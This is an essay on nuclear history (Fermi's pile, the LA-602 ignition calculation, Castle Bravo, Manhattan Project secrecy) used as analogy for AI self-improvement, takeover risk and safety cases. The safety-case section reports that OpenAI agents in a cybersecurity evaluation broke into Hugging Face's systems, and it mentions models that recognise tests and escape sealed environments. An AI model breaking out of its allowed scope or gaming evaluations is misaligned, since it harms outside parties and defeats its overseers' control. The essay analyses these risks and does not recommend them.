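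Rutherford was right that none of the nuclear reactions known in 1933 could supply useful power, but he had no way of knowing about reactions that nobody had discovered. This suggests that when an expert calls something impossible, it is good evidence that known methods won't work but weak evidence that undiscovered ones won't.

Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that dismissed ideas are likely to succeed, however. People remember "moonshine" because he was wrong, and they have mostly forgotten the dismissed ideas that went nowhere, including Szilard's plan for beryllium. If an AI researcher calls an intelligence explosion impossible, the listener should ask for the argument and give the bare opinion little weight, but Rutherford's mistake isn't evidence of whether an explosion is coming.

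Szilard drew a different and seemingly more useful distinction. According to Anderson, Szilard liked to say that Fermi's way of being conservative was to play down the chance that a chain reaction would work, whereas his own was to assume it would work and take precautions. The two men could therefore have agreed that the chance was 10% and still disagreed about what to do.

### Counting neutrons before the threshold

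A neutron released inside a lump of uranium can split another nucleus, but it can also escape or be absorbed without causing fission. The multiplication factor, k, accounts for these losses. Uranium releases more than two neutrons per fission, so physicists had to keep the losses below roughly half.

They mixed uranium with graphite because slow neutrons cause more fissions in natural uranium, and graphite slows neutrons without absorbing many. Gathering the uranium into lumps cut neutron losses further. In September 1941, a test at Columbia gave k = 0.87, too low for a pile of any size to sustain a chain reaction. Purer materials and a better arrangement then raised k to about 1.04 for uranium oxide and 1.07 for uranium metal. These values are for an infinitely large pile, from which no neutrons escape. A real pile loses some neutrons, but a larger pile loses a smaller share, so the remaining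 problem was to work out how large the pile had to be.

Fermi's team built the reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. They stacked bricks of graphite and uranium in layers and took a neutron reading as the pile grew. Uranium emits a few neutrons without any outside trigger, and in a pile with k below 1 each of them starts a chain that dies out. If S neutrons appear in each round, the total settles at

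S · (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S / (1 − k)

A pile with k = 0.9 multiplies its natural neutrons by 10, one with k = 0.99 by 100, and one with k = 0.999 by 1,000. The neutron count therefore rises without limit as k approaches 1, and its reciprocal falls to zero.

The readings below come from Fermi's own account, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). The last column gives the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the reading. This quantity allows for the pile's growing size and reaches zero when k reaches 1.

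| Layers | Reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady value | – |

Fermi plotted the last column and saw that it would reach zero at about layer 56. Extending a straight line through two of the values works nearly as well: layers 15 and 29 give a threshold at layer 49, layers 45 and 51 give layer 54, and layers 51 and 54 give layer 56. The early forecasts were rough, but they erred on the safe side by predicting the threshold too soon.

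These measurements mattered because theory alone had not been accurate enough. The team had planned a larger pile and found during construction that a smaller one would do. Fermi later concluded that earlier experiments had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is about half the increase in k that would make a hand-controlled reactor impossible for anyone to control.

### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

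The finished pile had 57 layers, about one more than it needed. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction down. With all of them removed, k was about 1.0006.

At that value, 10,000 neutrons become 10,006 in the next round, and the number doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 rounds. In a graphite pile, a neutron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, so if fission released every neutron immediately, the power would double in just over a second and grow about 400-fold in ten seconds. Yudkowsky gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second for this case, which would require much shorter rounds, closer to those in a reactor that uses water instead of graphite.

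The actual pile was far slower because of delayed neutrons. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from the breakdown of fission products, between a fraction of a second and about a minute after the fission. Their average delay is about 13 seconds, which adds 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, to the average round. So 1,155 rounds take about 99 seconds instead of one second. A fuller calculation that treats short and long delays separately gives 77 seconds.

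The delay helps only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep growing. The other 99.35% of neutrons, called prompt neutrons, have a multiplication factor of k × 0.9935, which exceeds 1 when k exceeds 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065. Above that value the reactor is prompt critical, meaning that the prompt neutrons sustain growth by themselves and the delayed ones no longer slow it.

The doubling times in this table assume a neutron lifetime of one millisecond and the standard delays for uranium-235.

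| k | Factor for prompt neutrons alone | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.9941 | 77 seconds |
| 1.003 | 0.9965 | 5.5 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 1.0000 | 0.6 seconds |
| 1.01 | 1.0034 | 0.2 seconds |

Raising k by less than 1%, from the first row to the last, makes growth about 400 times faster.

Near k = 1, the reactor's power changed slowly. Fermi found that with a control rod one centimetre from the position where k equals 1, the neutron level took about four hours to change substantially. An operator could hold the power steady by moving the rod a centimetre or two every so often. This safety margin came from delayed neutrons, a natural feature of fission that engineers could not have added. Without them, the same small errors would have mattered within minutes.

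### What happened on 2 December 1942

On the morning of the test, George Weil pulled the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, as it should while k is below 1, and Fermi correctly predicted where. At 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In the afternoon, he asked Weil to pull the control rod out another foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, that this time the count would keep climbing without levelling off, which it did.

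In the popular account, the reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat this in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, and calculate a 16,000-fold rise from the fourteen doublings, but both numbers are doubtful.

The 28-minute figure comes from the account in the U.S. Department of Energy's booklet, in which Weil withdraws the rod at 3:25 p.m. and Fermi stops the reaction at 3:53. But a footnote there gives Anderson's correction of the starting time to 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* puts the start at 3:42. Argonne National Laboratory gives 28 minutes as the time it took to achieve a self-sustaining reaction, at 3:53. Anderson recalled that Fermi announced that the pile was critical, waited a minute, then another, and had the emergency rod dropped when the anxiety seemed too much to bear.

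The two-minute doubling time may come from a confusion of terms. Fermi reports that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out. He also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, but this is the time the intensity takes to grow 2.72-fold, which corresponds to doubling every 83 seconds. Either rate would produce far more than a 16,000-fold rise in 28 minutes. Growth that day could have been slower if Weil left part of the rod inside.

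Fermi's report also lets us check the size of the rise. The first run ended at about half a watt, which corresponds by his conversion formula to about 2.2 million counts per minute at the centre of the pile. A 16,000-fold rise to that level would have started from about 130 counts, fewer than the 221 he had measured when only 29 layers were in place. On the afternoon of 2 December the pile had 57 layers and was just short of the threshold, so the final rise probably began above the 12,400 counts measured at layer 54. If so, the rise was less than 200-fold.

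Accounts differ about how the run ended. Anderson and the Department of Energy's booklet say that Fermi ordered the emergency rod in, while Fermi's report says that the automatic safety device pulled in the safety rods.

The physics is the same either way, but a 16,000-fold rise makes the experiment look more dangerous because it suggests that Fermi let the reaction run much further than he probably did.

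### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky treats k as a return on investment. A neutron put into the pile yields k neutrons, and research effort put into AI yields some further research ability. As with neutrons, a small change in the return can decide whether improvements die away or build on one another. An observer who sees only the output may not notice how close the return is to the threshold, and may expect the next addition to have the same modest effect as the last.

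He extends the comparison to prompt criticality. An AI system that must wait for new chip factories resembles a reactor that depends on delayed neutrons, while the self-improving system of the fast-takeoff view is "prompt critical" in his terms. This is the most useful part of the comparison because it separates two questions that writers often merge: whether improvements sustain themselves at all, and whether they can do so without the slow steps. Long training runs and chip construction might keep AI progress manageable even after the loop becomes self-sustaining, but they would stop doing so if faster forms of improvement could sustain the loop by themselves.

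Yudkowsky stresses that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict what each movement of the rod would do. If Fermi had simply added bricks to see what happened, or assumed the neutron graph would keep following the same pattern, the result could have been a disaster in the middle of Chicago. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands intelligence this well, so nobody can make comparable predictions about an AI system that improves itself.

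*If Anyone Builds It* notes that Chicago Pile-1 had no containment building, and that Compton never asked the university's president for permission, because he expected a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding the pile prevented an accident, and that inspectors and rulebooks would have been little help to people who did not know how it worked. They also warn that although every self-reinforcing process has a limit, the limit may be far above the level at which the process kills people.

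Fermi's knowledge was essential, but his team also took extensive precautions. They tested about thirty smaller piles first. On the day the reactor first ran, they had an automatic safety rod, a weighted emergency rod on a rope, a man with an axe to cut the rope, and three people standing above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. They had rehearsed the procedure beforehand. They understood enough to know that cadmium would work, and the precautions protected them in case they had misunderstood something else. Compton worried about "some new, unforeseen development". The physicists did not see how the pile could explode like a bomb, but a runaway reaction could have spread radioactive material through Chicago.

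Yudkowsky and Soares also credit Fermi with stopping at k = 1.0006 when he could have had the rod pulled further, but Fermi reported that value with all the cadmium already out. No movement of a rod could therefore have made this pile prompt critical. The decision to stop building at layer 57 set the limit. For AI, this suggests that limits on what people build may be more dependable than limits on how they operate it.

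The claim about AI developers' ignorance is harder to dispute. Developers can often forecast how a larger system will score on a familiar test, but they do it by extending a trend, and Yudkowsky warns against trusting trends. Fermi extended a trend too, but he knew from theory which quantity to plot. The raw count rose from 1,360 to 4,400 between layers 45 and 51, and those two readings alone don't show that it would have no steady value by layer 57. Fermi could predict this from the reciprocal of the count, which would reach zero at the threshold. AI researchers have no agreed quantity that would reach zero as AI research approached a threshold, although some have begun to measure parts of the feedback.

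### Objections to the comparison

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts distinguishes the behaviour of a single pile from the history of explosives. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was about 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. Grace objects to concluding from the analogy that AI will also make a sudden jump of this kind, a mistake that readers who only half-remember the comparison can easily make.

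Grace argues that criticality does little to explain that jump. Conventional explosives also rely on chain reactions. Nuclear weapons were so much stronger because nuclei store far more energy than chemical bonds, with no usable source of energy in between. She also rejects the idea that the need for a critical mass explains why nobody built weak nuclear weapons first. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first bomb. Even if explosive power had risen smoothly over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

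She finds no obvious counterpart to this energy gap in AI. Electronic circuits switch far faster than brain cells, which could be such a gap, but companies already sell AI systems with many intermediate levels of ability, whereas in 1940 nobody sold a bomb ten times as strong as TNT. Her objection therefore refutes the argument from the history of the bomb but not Yudkowsky's, which, as she recognises, concerns the pile.

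Another objection, common in online discussions, is that the mechanisms differ. In a pile, the uranium and graphite determine k and stay practically unchanged as neutrons multiply, so having more neutrons does not raise k. In AI self-improvement, the system's growing capability also sets the rate of growth, because a more capable system does better research. Some critics suggest fire as a closer comparison, since a fire needs enough heat to sustain itself and then produces more heat.

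This difference doesn't make AI look safer. We can still treat k as the amount of further improvement that each improvement brings, but k may then change as the system improves. Diminishing returns to research would lower k and slow progress. But if better systems are good enough at finding improvements, k can rise past the threshold without people doing anything more to raise it.

In a real pile, k stays nearly constant only at low power. In Chicago, changes in air pressure and cold air from an open window altered k slightly, but at half a watt the reaction produced too little heat to change it noticeably. A power reactor heats itself enough to change its k, so its operators also have to understand that effect.

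Fermi's method also depended on k staying fixed while he took each reading. He could move a rod, wait for the neutron count to settle, compare it with his prediction and only then take the next step. AI companies can still do something similar while people decide how much research to automate and how much computing power to give it. If AI systems made those decisions, k could change before anyone had finished taking a reading.

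## The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

In 1942, physicists working on the bomb considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had to answer the question by calculation, because the first test to ignite it would have killed everyone. Fermi's team, by contrast, could bring Chicago Pile-1 towards criticality one layer at a time and stop if a reading looked wrong.

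### Teller's question

Edward Teller raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley. He was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei also release energy if they fuse. Teller asked whether a fission bomb might start this reaction in the open air, with each heated region igniting the next until the whole atmosphere had burned.

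In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, went to warn Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) also places Teller's warning in 1942.

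Teller later had Emil Konopinski work through the problem in detail at Los Alamos. They and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the results in report LA-602, dated August 1946. That was a year after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, but Bethe insisted that the physicists had known the answer before the test. Fermi still offered bets at Trinity on whether the air would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension.

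### Energy gained and energy lost

Burning can spread through air only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates across a wide range of temperatures.

They began with the gain. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists adopted a policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic version, any two nuclei that touched would react, each reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), and all of that energy would stay where it was released. If T is the temperature, also in MeV, each nitrogen nucleus then gains about

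0.42 · √T MeV per microsecond

The square root appears because nuclei move faster as they get hotter, and faster nuclei collide more often.

The heated air loses energy mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent enough for most of these X-rays to escape the heated region. The physicists defined a safety factor as the energy lost divided by the energy gained. If the factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out whatever temperature it starts at.

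They found that the ratio of energy loss to energy gain stays above 1, but falls to a minimum of about 1.6 at slightly over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. At 10 MeV the formula gives a gain of 1.3 MeV per microsecond, so the loss would be a little over 2. They called this narrowing of the margin disquieting, but they had deliberately overstated the gain, and no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. By their estimate, heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and they expected at most 1% to go there. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

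The three physicists also argued that much larger bombs could not ignite the atmosphere, because X-rays leaving a big enough fireball would hit hot electrons and carry off extra energy. This process is called Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke nevertheless read the report as leaving the danger open for much larger bombs. Its abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, does limit one reassurance to bombs of roughly the size "now under consideration".

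On the last page of the report, the three physicists conceded that some less simple form of burning might sustain itself. They called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

### Three in a million

Compton is supposed to have set a limit on the risk he would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, he would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure came out slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reprints her words.

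Buck's version therefore contains both a limit and a result just below it, which later writers have tended to merge. Horgan also changes the number to "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

The physicist H. C. Dudley retold Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, and Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He wrote that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. AI Impacts points out that Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it, but this is weak evidence because people often leave newspaper errors uncorrected.

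The figure of three in a million can't have come from LA-602, which gives a ratio of energies and no numerical probability. It may have been a limit that Compton had in mind, but almost certainly no one calculated it. Anyone who cites it as the risk the physicists took at Trinity is probably wrong.

Bethe's "impossible" is also stronger than his earlier testimony to the Senate's atomic energy committee, where, according to Time, he said that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". The physics had not changed. "Extremely unlikely" is closer to the conclusion of LA-602, and it leaves open the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

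If Compton's limit was a three-in-a-million chance, it is hard to say whether that was strict enough. AI Impacts multiplies that chance by the 1945 world population of 2.3 billion and gets about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Compton also told Buck that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the Trinity test.

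Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when news reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the planet. One team put the risk below 2 in 100 million and called this bound safe. The physicist Adrian Kent argued that the acceptable risk should be no more than one in a quadrillion per year, even without counting future generations. A developer who could calculate the risk from AI would still have to choose between limits this far apart.

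### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, American weapons designers got a different fusion calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe (1950) gives the expected yield as six megatons and the actual yield as 15. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites a newspaper report from April 1954 that put the expected yield at four to six megatons. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, or nearly four times if the expected yield was four megatons.

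The designers' error concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leaves a neutron free to react again. The bomb therefore produced much more tritium than the designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

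Skilled physicists had left out a reaction that mattered, and the resulting error, a factor of 2.5, was larger than the 1.6 margin in LA-602. But Bravo's designers were making a best estimate of the yield and ignored a reaction they thought unimportant, whereas LA-602 calculated an upper limit on the danger by assuming that every doubtful reaction would happen. If Bravo's designers had done the same, they would have counted the lithium-7 as fuel and planned for a much bigger explosion.

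Pessimistic assumptions protect against errors in known processes but not against processes that nobody has thought of. Even after a calculation shows that a catastrophe is impossible, some risk remains:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(the calculation is wrong) × P(catastrophe if it is wrong)

Suppose that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and that an error would leave a 1% chance of disaster. Both numbers are invented, but together they give a risk of one in 100,000, about three times Compton's supposed limit. Independent checks would reduce this risk more than a larger safety factor would. LA-602 got few independent checks from outside the government because it stayed classified until 1973.

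### Why AI developers cannot copy LA-602

People often draw the lesson that AI developers should calculate the chance of catastrophe before they build a dangerous system, and stop if it is too high. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to do this, citing Compton's example.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to do the calculation for AI. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction and that theories of intelligence lack the firm foundation of nuclear physics. Konopinski and his colleagues knew what could add energy to the reaction and what would remove it, and they could express both in the same unit. AI researchers would need to know which abilities make a system dangerous and how reliably training and safeguards control those abilities, and they have no common unit for the two.

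Published estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In the collection AI Impacts made in late 2023, the lowest was about a 1% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover, given by two self-described optimists. At the other end was Yudkowsky's view that a powerful AI built with the methods of the time would be "roughly certain to kill everybody". Christiano put the risk of extinction at 10–20%. In a survey of AI researchers, the median answer for outcomes as bad as extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

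These numbers are judgements. They may be reasonable, and a median of 5% among people who know the field is a good reason to worry. But they can't be corrected by measurement, whereas a critic of LA-602 could point to a particular assumption, measure how often nitrogen nuclei react and correct the answer. Someone who disagrees with a 10% estimate can only offer another number or dispute the reasons behind it, and nobody can say how much a given safety measure should lower the estimate.

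Physicists can also put an upper limit on a risk by looking for similar events in nature. For the collider at Brookhaven, they argued that cosmic rays had been striking the moon for billions of years without destroying it. Depending on the assumptions, this put the upper limit on the collider's risk between two in 100 billion and one in 100,000. AI has no such record, because people have never dealt with an intelligence more capable than all of them.

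A closer precedent may be genetic engineering in the 1970s, when biologists began combining DNA from different organisms. They feared creating a dangerous germ and had neither the theory nor the data to calculate the risk. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a pause on some experiments, and researchers complied. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, most of the work resumed under strict guidelines, which the authorities relaxed as experience accumulated. Berg later said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but that caution had been sensible without data. Biologists could learn by running the safer experiments first. AI developers can learn the same way by starting with weaker systems, but only if those systems are a good guide to stronger ones.

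### Safety cases

Some AI developers now propose to write safety cases for their systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that gives the reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe enough for the setting where it will operate. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. LA-602 was much like a safety case, but its main evidence was physics, whereas an AI safety case has to rely on tests of the system and on the safeguards around it.

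OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. This would move safety cases to an earlier stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, describes them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, but a model can do damage during training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

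According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the documentation would cover three kinds of safeguard: training that does not reward cheating, sealed test environments that developers have tried to break out of, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, 卜 says that during the review, someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer could veto the run.

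The dissenting report is a good idea because it deals directly with the chance that the argument is wrong. But the reviewers would work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was not sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out fully.

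### One question or many

Trinity showed that one bomb of one size did not ignite the air, but people soon raised the question again for other explosions. Before the Navy's 1946 bomb tests, scientists worried about a chain reaction in seawater, a concern that Bethe (1946) called "very well taken". Others later asked about the hydrogen bomb. Each time, physicists could again compare the energy gained with the energy lost. For air, they had already done so at temperatures far higher than any bomb could reach.

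A safety case for one AI model may tell developers little about the next. The next model may have abilities that the tests did not look for, or it may recognise the tests. Developers therefore have to argue the case again for each system, and the risks add up. If each new system independently carries a risk p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n systems is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Twenty systems carry a combined risk of about 1 in 17,000 if p is three in a million, and 18% if p is 1%. The actual total could be lower if developers learn from each system, or higher if each is more dangerous than the last. Either way, a limit that looks strict for one system may allow too much risk across a whole industry.

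OpenAI has also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. In LA-602, temperature was enough to calculate how fast the air would gain and lose energy, but nobody knows how to calculate how dangerous a model is from its perplexity.

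## The Manhattan Project as a race: secrecy, momentum and failed control

Small groups of physicists worked on the Chicago reactor and the calculation about the atmosphere, but building the bomb took an organisation with more than 100,000 workers. Many writers on AI mean that organisation when they mention the Manhattan Project. Some treat it as a model of how a government can reach a powerful technology before its rivals. Others see it as a case of scientists who joined a race for a reason that turned out to be wrong and then could not control what they had started.

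### Three slow years and three fast ones

The United States took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord divides this period into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment that cost $15 million, and three years of major commitment that cost more than 100 times as much. The major commitment began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the government gave the project high priority for supplies.

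The whole programme cost $1.83 billion, or about 0.75% of one year's national output. This was a huge sum for one weapon, but the United States spent as much on the war in nine days. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, but about 500,000 people worked on the project in total, because conditions were bad and many workers quit.

Little of the money went to science. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60% of it, the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, took 20%, and the Los Alamos laboratory took 4%. Nobody knew which way of separating uranium would work best, so the project paid for several at once. It also pursued a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in parallel, and the air force dropped one of each within three days.

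The three slow years are as instructive as the fast ones, because a race that looks inevitable in hindsight depended for a while on one physicist's persistence. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, received the report and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

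The MAUD report estimated the explosion at about a quarter of its actual size, which was close enough for planning, but it underestimated the cost of a uranium plant by a factor of more than 40. AI developers have nearly the opposite problem, since they can budget for a training run but can't predict with much confidence what the resulting system will be able to do.

### The German bomb that did not exist

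The scientists built the bomb mainly because they feared Germany would build one first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, warned the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon. They thought the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, even if Britain never intended to attack with it.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany's war office had a secret nuclear project by the spring of 1939, and in April 1942 German physicists ran a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before American physicists did. Germany could probably have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

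Germany had driven out half of its leading nuclear physicists. Those who remained wrongly concluded from their measurements that graphite was unsuitable for reactors, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In 1942, just as the American effort was becoming enormous, the German authorities decided against a full-scale bomb programme.

The Allies did surprisingly little to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. Ord notes that the United States made a serious effort to investigate the German programme only after the Normandy landings of June 1944. That November, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

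Work at Los Alamos continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team there, left at the end of 1944 because he had joined to counter the German threat. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, others because they thought it might save American lives in the war against Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

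Two facts made it easy to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan, so the bomb had a new use. And about two-thirds of the project's money went on construction, much of which was finished by then, so completing the bomb cost far less than starting again would have. This kind of momentum isn't necessarily irrational, because each further step may look cheap for what it delivers. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, made a worse argument, that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

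Some scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned of an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi considered demonstrations but reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. In July, Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him, and Groves dismissed many of the signatories.

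Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks racing was still a sensible response to what the scientists knew in 1939. This seems right, but it doesn't excuse how long the Allies went without checking on Germany's progress. Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they built up their missile forces to close a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

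A government or company that justifies rushing AI development by pointing to a rival should keep checking what the rival is doing and decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down. Slowing down may be harder with AI than it was with the bomb. The bomb needed a new military purpose once Germany was out of the race, whereas someone will always have another reason to continue developing an AI system that is useful in medicine, finance and war.

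### Szilard's campaign to withhold results

Szilard had tried to prevent a German bomb by keeping physicists quiet. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he meant to ask Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to discuss chain reactions, but he caught a bad cold. By the time he recovered, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had all thought of chain reactions independently within about a week. Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold off publishing for a time. Joliot-Curie's group refused, and in April it published measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting about fission.

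Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, to delay a paper that pointed towards the plutonium bomb.

Szilard's story appeals to people who worry about AI because he foresaw a dangerous technology and tried to do something about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a study by Katja Grace to check whether the usual version of the story was true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). According to Hatz, Grace found that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best. His efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their research might lead.

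The graphite case shows why his influence is hard to judge. Germany's mistake about graphite was a serious handicap, and publishing Fermi's measurements could have corrected it. But Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so they might have missed Fermi's as well.

The campaign still suggests which secrets are worth trying to keep. Secrecy could not hide the idea of a chain reaction, because it was obvious to anyone who knew about fission. It was more likely to work for the graphite results, because the Germans already had their own figure and saw no reason to repeat the measurement. AI researchers who withhold a discovery usually can't tell which kind of secret they have. If several laboratories are working on the same problem, it is safer to assume another will soon find the answer.

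### How much time secrecy bought

Groves's wartime security was much stricter than Szilard's informal appeals, but Soviet spies got through it. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, so Soviet scientists had it at about the same time as the Americans. In 1943 spies reported that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied a total of 10,000 typewritten pages.

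Attempts at secrecy also gave information away. When well-known physicists stopped publishing, Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released an official account of the project. For the second edition, he removed a sentence about a problem in the Hanford reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and found the omission.

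Ord concludes that an AI company with security as good as that of Los Alamos would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He therefore rejects the plan of building more powerful AI first and leaving most of the safety work until just before it reaches human level. If rivals are close behind, developers will have no time for the safety work at that point, so they have to do it while they are making AI more powerful.

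His conclusion is sound, but secrecy worked better than it first appears. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the American test. Historians often estimate that spying saved it one to two years. On that estimate, the American lead would have been 61 to 73 months without spies, so espionage removed between a fifth and a third of it and left about four years.

Most of that lead came from materials and facilities that a spy could not carry away. A Soviet scientist with a perfect drawing of the bomb still needed uranium, a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. A trained AI model is a set of numbers in a file, so someone who steals the file has the finished product. The thief still needs computer chips to run the model, and many more to train a successor, but does not have to repeat the original training. The theft of an AI model could therefore reduce its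 owner's lead by a larger share than Fuchs's documents reduced the American lead.

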